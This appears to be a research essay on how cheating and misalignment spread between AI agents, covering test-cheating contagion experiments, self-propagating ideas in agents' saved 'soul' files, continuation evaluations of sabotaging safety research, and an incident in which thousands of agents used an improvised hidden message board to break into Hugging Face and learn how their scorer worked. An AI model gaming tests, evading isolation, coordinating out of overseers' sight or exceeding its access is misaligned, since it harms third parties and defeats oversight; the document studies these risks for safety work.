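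Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid formed teams of 4 or 16 agents with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

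Agents in these live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too, which could account for part of the gap. Later experiments avoided this by planting the cheats. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated, with 78 agents per condition.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
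|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view probably comes from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had a team and an empty record but not the sentence. Agents working alone without the sentence cheated about as rarely as those with a team, so the lack of a team is unlikely to explain the difference. Telling an agent how its work will be judged can therefore cause a lot of cheating, even if the agent has seen no example of it.

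Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view, so it evidently recognized the problem.

### Payoff, permission or method

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to acceptance and −r to breaking the rule. Honest code can't be accepted here, so if the agent puts no value on reporting the fault, cheating is its best response whenever the probability that a cheat will be accepted is above r. Seeing an accepted cheat could raise the agent's estimate of that probability, which is information about payoffs. It could also lower r by suggesting that nobody takes the rule seriously, which is the inferred permission described earlier. Or it could show the agent a method it hadn't thought of.

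Vaid tried to separate these explanations by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. If agents were cheating only to gain acceptance, far fewer should have copied it after the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. With no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated.

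Approval clearly encourages copying, but a demonstration alone is often enough to cause it. The agents could also run the visible tests themselves, so an agent that saw a rejected cheat could still confirm that the code passed. Some agents may have trusted that result more than the rejection label.

Other results suggest that agents respond to payoffs. When agents saw six honest teammates fail and none cheat, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The agents who saw the failures had no cheating to copy, but they had learned that honest code was being rejected.

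Some agents may not have realised that the test was wrong. When Vaid added a note saying the test was known to be faulty, the rate at which GPT-4.1 copied an accepted cheat fell from 86% to 44%, and Terra's rate fell from 61% to 32%. Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%.

An agent that cheats only because it thinks cheating is allowed should stop when reminded of the rule. Vaid tested this with a chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. The agents seem to have given more weight to what the system accepted than to a teammate's reminder. Repeating the warning helped when the cheat had no label. In that experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

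#### A probe for permission

Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two small open models. As a probe, Vaid used the average difference in activity between prompts with and without a statement that cheating on the tests was permitted, then measured how far other prompts moved the model's activity in the same direction, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted).

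The score was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) after the model saw an accepted cheat, and 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) after it saw the same cheat without labels. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference is about −0.04 to 0.32. The probe results are therefore good evidence that seeing a cheat affects the model somewhat as permission does, but weak evidence that the label adds to this effect. The probe might also respond to any text about getting past the tests.

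Vaid took these readings while the cheat was in the context, so they don't show a lasting change. A reading on a new problem after a context reset would be more informative.

### From one problem to the next

To test whether cheating carried over, Vaid had agents solve one problem while seeing either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were in one conversation, 70% of the exposed agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the unexposed ones. In another experiment, the first agent wrote notes and a fresh agent solved the second problem with only those notes. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time when the first agent had been exposed and 32% when it had not.

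| What the second problem's solver had | Exposed | Unexposed | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole first conversation (84 runs per group) | 70% | 32% | 38 points | 24 to 52 points |
| Only the first agent's notes (168 runs per group) | 39% | 32% | 7 points | −3 to 17 points |

The intervals treat every run as independent. They are approximate because many runs used the same problems.

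Within one conversation, the carry-over is too large to be due to chance, and a value below 24 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. When only the notes are passed on, there may be no carry-over, but it could also be as large as 17 points, nearly half of the effect within one conversation, so the result doesn't show that handing over through notes is safe. Ruling out a carry-over of 10 points in either direction would take an equivalence test with about 370 runs per group.

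The handover seems to have weakened the effect. The carry-over was 31 points smaller than in the single conversation, with an interval from about 14 to 48 points. The two results come from separate experiments, but the unexposed groups in both cheated at the same rate.

Exposure could affect the fresh agent only through the notes, so it would be useful to know what they contained. A note that the check accepts code written for the faulty test should affect the next agent more than a note about the algorithm.

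The larger carry-over also has several possible causes. An exposed agent's conversation could include the teammate's cheat, the label on that cheat and the agent's own cheating on the first problem. The agent may have continued its own pattern of cheating, remembered the method or still believed that cheats are accepted. Researchers could delete the teammate's code from the conversation but keep the agent's own, or do the reverse. They could also tell half of the agents that hidden tests will check the second problem. An agent that had cheated only to get its work accepted should then stop cheating.

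The new problem had the same kind of fault as the first and came with the same rule, so the agents may have carried over only a narrow lesson about faulty tests. To show that they had become more willing to break rules in general, Vaid would have needed to test them with a different temptation, such as a chance to read a private file.

#### The networks' second problem

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. On the second problem, none of 3,055 did.

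That last result doesn't test whether cheating carries over when an exposed agent moves to a new problem, because each agent worked on only one. Each network had 191 unplanted agents, counted once in each of four rounds, so four networks give 3,056, almost exactly the number reported. The second problem must have gone to separate networks whose agents had never seen the first. The result does show that a planted cheat can fail to spread at all on some problems.

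### Cheating that outlasts the cheater

Hu and colleagues also tested carry-over between problems, by showing 14 models accepted solutions from two others that had learned to cheat in training. The solutions were always for other tasks, so a model that copied a cheat had to apply it to a new problem. In a separate test, a cheating model and one without that training worked through 12 tasks with a shared memory of past submissions and results.

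The table shows how often five of these models cheated when the cheating model was a small Qwen coder.

| Model | With five solutions to other tasks | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Copying was close to zero when the solutions came from versions of the Qwen coder made without part of the training that taught it to cheat, so reading another model's code did not by itself cause the copying.

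These numbers are not directly comparable with Vaid's, because Hu and colleagues' instructions did not forbid cheating. The Qwen coder mostly cheated by adding a file that changed how test results were reported. A model could have mistaken this file for part of the team's normal set-up. The other trained model mostly cheated by ending the program before the tests ran, which looks less like ordinary code. Claude Opus 4.7 copied this method in only 15.2% of cases.

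GPT-5.5 can still cheat, despite its low rate. In another test, models that failed at first got the error messages and up to eight more rounds. GPT-5.5 then cheated at least once on 14.5% of the tasks it had first failed when it had three of the Qwen coder's solutions, and on 24.9% when it had ten. The estimates are noisy, and more attempts give more chances to cheat. But a model that uses an available cheat only after honest work fails may well be responding to payoffs.

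#### Why a chain can keep cheating

Hu and colleagues also built chains of six agents, all running on the same model. The first agent saw solutions from a trained cheater, and each later agent saw only solutions from the agent before it. In several chains on hard problems, cheating continued long after the trained cheater had left.

A short calculation shows how this can happen without any agent changing. If each agent sees k accepted solutions, and a small fraction x of them are cheats, the chance of seeing exactly one cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats successfully after seeing one cheat, and u the probability that it solves a problem honestly after seeing none. The next agent's accepted solutions will contain about kxθ cheats for every u honest ones, so the fraction of cheats is multiplied by about kθ/u at each step.

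If k is 5, θ is 10% and u is 40%, this factor is 1.25, and a 4% share of cheats grows to 5% and then 6.25%. If the problems are easier and u is 80%, the factor is 0.625, and the share falls to 2.5% and then 1.6%. The agents copy a single cheat equally readily in both cases, but the easier problems leave more honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

Every agent in such a chain starts with the same weights and no memory of its own. The cheating is stored in the code they pass on, so it continues even after the original cheater is gone. Removing the cheats from that code would stop it.

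The text can also become more persuasive as agents rewrite it. In one set of chains running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, comments justifying the cheat became more common and more convincing. Qwen3 235B cheated 66.9% of the time after seeing five solutions from the end of such a chain, compared with 12.1% after seeing solutions from the trained model that had started the chain.

Honest agents may notice defection spreading and still fail to stop it. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, Vaid, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) observed agents that reported a cheat to the group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. Warnings in Vaid's experiments were also much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, which suggests another reason for such failures.

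### Ideas that survive a wiped context

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured persistence in two ways. In the programming team described earlier, another language model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clearly advocating the planted idea, counted as adoption. The scores show what an agent would pass on to its next session, but not what it would do in that session, because the researchers didn't restart the agents from these files.

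The researchers did restart agents in a second set-up, in which pairs of agents exchanged messages and lost their context after each session. Ordinary files, including notes, survived, as did a "soul" file, which the software inserted into the agent's system prompt every time it started. The researchers planted an idea in the first agent's soul file and checked whether its partner saved the idea. They then paired agents that had saved it with new ones, for up to ten steps.

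To test whether the original idea had survived, the researchers let an agent read its files and then asked it indirect questions. For example, they asked an agent that had absorbed a message about the moral status of AI systems for tips on shutting down a fleet of old agents. It was reluctant to help and said it was the wrong one to ask because it had "just read files documenting a covenant" between minds.

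Agents were much more likely to pass on the planted text if they had saved it in the soul file. In tests where the text asked agents to perform a specific action, 88% of those that took it up saved it there, and they passed it on in 55% of their next encounters, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere. In most cases where agents in the second group failed to pass it on, they never tried, often because they overlooked or dismissed the instructions. A harmful note can therefore sit in a file with little effect until something loads it into the context.

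Some messages kept spreading after losing their original content. For example, a text about American dominance turned into a technical note about agents' dependence on their computer infrastructure. If the researchers had measured only whether agents passed something on, they would have overestimated how well the ideology survived.

Changing the files could also reverse the effect. When the researchers added a warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's soul file, the agent almost never adopted such an idea. It also often persuaded its partner to remove the message from the partner's file.

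These results show that text can carry a change through repeated resets. They don't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers used an automated search to find messages that spread well, and most of the agents had little else to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Carrying on misconduct already in the context

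An agent may also take over work in which something has already gone wrong. A misalignment continuation evaluation tests whether a model carries on with earlier misconduct recorded in its context, usually as if the model had done it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes one such evaluation. The researchers had another model generate realistic attempts to sabotage safety research, cut them off at various points and let the tested model continue.

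Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. None of the four started sabotage on its own in the institute's other tests, so the record in the context seems to have led the first three to sabotage. However, all four could tell the tests from real use when asked, and may have behaved better as a result.

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios. Each scenario listed three harmful earlier actions and offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. With a neutral prompt, the rate of unsafe choices ranged from 0% for several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options were reordered, so their order explains part of its result.

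Adding one sentence that told the model to stay consistent with the earlier strategy raised the rate of unsafe choices to 96% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Opus 4.7. With the same sentence and a harmless history, no model chose an unsafe option more than 8% of the time. These models were probably following the instruction rather than developing a preference for harm. The neutral prompt better tests whether a harmful history is enough by itself, but Rodríguez Salgado compared harmful and harmless histories only with the added sentence, so we can't tell how much of Gemini's 76% was due to the history.

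Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, but it cheated most of the time after seeing five of the Qwen coder's solutions and chose harm almost every time when told to be consistent. A low rate in one continuation test therefore seems to be poor evidence that a model resists bad examples in general.

#### When models recognise the record as foreign

Models may also notice that they didn't write the earlier turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written the earlier messages in a continuation test. In 88% of the records of misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 said the messages were not its own. A model that recognises this may drop the misconduct more readily than if it had written the messages itself, in which case the test would understate the risk.

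The 88% is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had no genuine misconduct by the same model to compare it with. Models can also disown their own work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its successful work on ordinary programming tasks.

Recognition is less of a problem when the question is whether one agent's misconduct affects another. In a real handover, the earlier work belongs to someone else, and the record could show that. Attributing the work to another agent won't necessarily protect the new one, however. Vaid found that all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 when it was presented as the agent's own earlier attempt.

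### Where each effect was stored

The results concern different levels of storage, which depend on what the tested agent could still read.

| Result | What the agent could still read | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid: 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | The teammate's cheat and its label | Context |
| Vaid: 70% against 32% on a new problem | The first conversation | Context |
| Vaid: 39% against 32% after a handover | The first agent's notes | Written memory, if the effect is real |
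| Hu and colleagues: cheating continues along a chain | Code from the previous agent | Written memory shared by the group |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues: ideas survive context wipes | Saved files, above all the soul file | Written memory |
| UK AISI and Rodríguez Salgado: models continue misconduct | A record of earlier misconduct | Context |

Hu and colleagues changed the weights only of the models they trained to cheat, so no model's weights changed through meeting another agent. To find out whether exposure to other agents' cheating can have the same effect as that training, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on records of teammates' accepted cheats and another on equally long honest records, then test both with an empty context.

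## What each finding supports in a safety claim

A developer whose agents have started to defect can change their incentives, clear their contexts, clean up their saved notes or retrain the model. Each remedy depends on a different explanation of why the agents defect, so evidence that justifies one may be irrelevant to another.

### Four claims and their remedies

The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest, with the least evidence that would support each one.

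| Claim | Minimum evidence | Remedy it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents defect when others do | Copies assigned at random to a defector defect more than copies assigned to a cooperator | Change the incentives or the company |
| They then defect on uninvolved agents | With their context intact, exposed copies also defect more on a new partner from outside the original group | Clear the context |
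| They continue after the source is gone | Restarted among new agents with only their saved notes, exposed copies defect more than copies with notes from an uneventful game | Clean the memory |
| Their trained dispositions have changed | With no earlier text, a model trained on the episode defects more than one trained on an equally long honest record | Retrain, or restore the earlier weights |

To show that defection continues after its source is gone, researchers must restart the agents as well as remove the first defector and watch the rest of the group. As the Stag Hunt showed, a group can keep defecting even though none of its members has changed. And if the agents' old conversations are still running, clearing the context may be enough to end the defection.

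More evidence for a weak claim doesn't establish a stronger one. Even ten thousand games in which agents retaliate against defectors don't show how those agents treat strangers. A strong claim can also be true when a weaker one is false. For example, a model trained to be greedy may defect on everyone regardless of what its partners do, in which case it isn't retaliating.

A developer can sometimes choose a remedy without knowing exactly why an agent defects. For example, if nothing has been saved outside the context, clearing it works whether the agent had come to expect less of others, inferred that defection was allowed, or was copying other agents. The cause matters more if the developer wants to keep the context, because an agent that inferred permission needs a clear rule, while one that expects defection needs information about its new partner.

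By these standards, Chang and colleagues showed that some agents describe themselves differently while the game is still in their context, but not that those agents defect against anyone who wasn't involved. Vaid's experiments strongly support the claim that agents cheat when others do. They also show that cheating carries over to a new problem within one conversation, but do not establish whether it continues after a handover through notes. Neither study supports the claim about trained dispositions.

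### What the wrong remedy costs

Suppose a developer mistakes a tit-for-tat player for an agent that has turned antisocial, and retrains it to cooperate unconditionally. The table shows what a partner earns from playing this agent for ten rounds, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier.

| Partner's strategy | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
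| Always defect | 14 | 50 |

A partner choosing between these two strategies did better by cooperating before the retraining but does better by defecting after it. The developer has therefore made the model easy to exploit and given every other agent a reason to do so. Claude Opus 4.8's losses to fraudulent suppliers, after Anthropic removed the business training its predecessor had, may be a real example of part of this harm.

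The opposite mistake is to remove one bad agent when the others have changed. Suppose agent A, in a group of 20, has written a lesson into a shared memory file, and eight others now defect because of it. Removing A only reduces the number of defectors from nine to eight, though the developer may believe it has solved the problem. Any new agent that reads the file may also defect, and if defectors copy the lesson into other files, the number can grow after A has gone.

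Clearing contexts and deleting notes usually takes less work than retraining, though the agents lose useful records along with harmful ones. When there is time, it makes sense to try the easier remedies first, one at a time, and check after each whether the defection returns, which also helps identify the cause.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised in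 OpenAI's store of software packages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. It also found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents mostly cooperated with one another and broke the rules in ways that harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face, so it would be misleading to say they became less cooperative in general. But the four claims still apply if "defecting" means joining the attack.

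#### Did agents join because others had?

One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". METR also found that over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. That timing could mean that the agents followed their peers or that they responded to the news that an attack would work.

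The agents' stated reasons favour the second explanation. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The classifiers found that 97 wanted access to the program that would grade them, or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. These counts are rough because the investigators didn't check them in detail and relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. An agent may also follow its peers without saying so.

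The attack looks in part like a best response to a mistaken belief. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They did not submit the computed flags because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted these flags and passed. Instead, they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Correcting their belief might well have prevented the attack, although it would have made cheating on the test easier.

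Selection also explains part of the 90%. According to OpenAI's incident report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This fits Anderson's suspicion that the agents on the board had already been looking for ways to cheat. The 90% was measured on agents that were mostly stuck, so it is weak evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would have reacted to the same messages.

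Still, the messages probably changed what some agents did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system, but it asked the board for consent and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it. Other agents agreed under pressure to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its score would normally refuse, but many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose.

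To measure the influence of peers, researchers could take an agent's transcript from just before it joined the attack and have the model continue from there many times. In some runs they would delete the reports that others were attacking, and in others they would delete the working exploit. METR couldn't do this with the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

#### Did the behaviour outlast its source?

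On July 6, OpenAI unknowingly wiped the agents' message board when it replaced the package store with a fresh copy after an outage. The agents quickly replaced the board. The store's log shows a new message at 16:01 on July 8, about 19 hours after the first of the new runs that METR examined began. Later that day, an agent that didn't know about this channel started what became the main board.

Surviving text did matter on July 19. Agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. Deleting those files would have closed this route. But the files gave the new agents a means of breaking in, which they may already have been willing to do.

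It is harder to say whether removing the leaders would have stopped the attack. METR identified eleven main coordinators. Their runs had all ended by early on July 12, and activity then fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, apparently because something outside the test shut them down.

#### Had training changed the model?

OpenAI found signs that training had changed the agents' disposition. During training, some agents left notes in shared systems, which others found and used the same systems to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that produced the main research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed systems outside the task more often. In one case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site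 didn't allow it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

The research model therefore seems to have entered the July test with a tendency to look for forbidden tools and unofficial channels when it got stuck. That tendency was probably a lasting change in its weights, but it came from rewards during training, not from watching other agents attack Hugging Face. Contact between agents may have contributed, because some of the rewarded behaviour began with notes that other agents had left. The size of that contribution is unknown because OpenAI's evidence is a trend during training, with no comparison model trained where agents couldn't leave notes.

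Context still made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce a model's rate of compromising infrastructure on ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, shut down the research models, locked away their weights and planned new alignment training. This was reasonable in an emergency, when containing the agents matters more than finding out why they acted. The evidence supports both retraining the model and fixing the impossible tasks, since the model had learned to look for unofficial routes and the tasks gave it a reason to use them. But because OpenAI changed so much at once, an absence of further attacks won't show which remedy worked.

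### Does the motive matter?

The strongest objection to distinguishing these causes is that the distinction makes no difference to the victim. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether the agents were chasing a score, following their peers or acting on a trained habit. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot", and it would still be one if every agent had been making a best response.

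The objection is stronger because, as Anderson points out, misalignment confined to a particular context can affect many instances at once. It might spread from agent to agent, or all the agents might read the same harmful text in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. Either could produce what he calls a "sudden turn" by a large group. Many accounts of catastrophic risk concern an AI that secretly pursues the same harmful goal in every context. Showing that a developer's models have no such goal does not rule out a sudden turn.

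Anderson is right about the danger, and nobody should wait to explain the agents' motives before stopping an attack. Knowing the cause still helps to predict what the agents will do next and to choose a remedy. If impossible tasks and a false belief about the scorer were the whole cause, the research model should behave well on solvable tasks with a known scorer. If the messages were the cause, fresh copies of the model should behave well until they read the messages. If training was the cause, fresh copies should look for unofficial channels whenever they get stuck, even on an unrelated test.

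The wiped board shows how a wrong diagnosis can lead to a false prediction. Anyone who blamed the old messages would have expected the agents to stay isolated after July 6, but their isolation ended within three days. The same person might have been right about the keys left in the package store, so a developer may need to identify more than one cause.

METR has asked for investigations that could settle such questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to examine what motives drove serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own work on the Hugging Face attack couldn't cover the role of training because the agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

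### What single-agent evaluations miss

A tit-for-tat player tested alone will seem harmless because it has nobody to retaliate against, and so will an agent that becomes antisocial only after meeting a defector. A trained tendency is easier to find, but only if the test includes whatever triggers it. To detect the research model's habit, for example, a test might need an impossible task and a way to reach other systems.

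Such tests also miss what agents can achieve together. On ExploitGym, an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn how the scorer worked and then try again. Agents on the board got around this by leaving scripts that reported on the scorer after the agents' runs had ended. METR found that one of these scripts sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to improve their own scripts.

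Even an accurate failure rate for one agent isn't enough to determine how many agents could fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of going wrong. If they fail independently, about ten will go wrong, and almost never more than 30. Now suppose a harmful text has a 1% chance of entering their shared environment, and all 1,000 go wrong if it does and none do otherwise. Each agent's risk is still 1%, and the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every agent fails at once. Testing agents one at a time in separate environments can't distinguish these cases.

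Researchers would have to test whole groups and report how much the results vary between them. They would need about 300 independent groups to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collective failure. It takes less testing to plant the harmful text or a scripted defector and measure how many agents follow. That can show how far a failure would spread, but not how often one would start.

Developers had published few tests of this kind by August 2026. Anderson found only two examples in system cards: some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities for Claude Opus 5, and a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete.

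Ordinary evaluations can still reveal part of the problem. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of both behaviours, so it knew of the tendencies before it saw how serious they could become.

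### Context-dependent misalignment in risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports distinguish a harmful goal that a model pursues everywhere from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a claim about each in the section title "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because a model with no lasting goal of its own could still copy a teammate that cheats.

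Anthropic's April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview discusses constraints on the propagation of context-dependent misalignment in a section under monitoring and security. That placement is sensible because how far such a failure spreads depends on which files, channels and permissions the agents share, as well as on the model.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), misalignment in high-stakes settings is the most formally worked out of the three threats in the company's August report. Anderson considers the report's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable and notes that it acknowledges context-dependent misalignment. But he thinks it underestimates the risk that many agents in critical positions will fail together. He also expects many of its arguments to stop working as models become more capable and receive more training in groups.

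OpenAI's incident report calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's plans include more training and evaluation for interactions between agents, and rules for escalating cases of unauthorised coordination between runs.

The conditions for the attack were not especially rare, though the attack may have been an outlier. OpenAI admits it can't easily ensure that every training task is solvable, and it trains models to be persistent because persistence is useful. Its researchers also told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. A safety case that relies on these conditions rarely coinciding should therefore include estimates of how often each occurs and how much more likely the others become when one is present.
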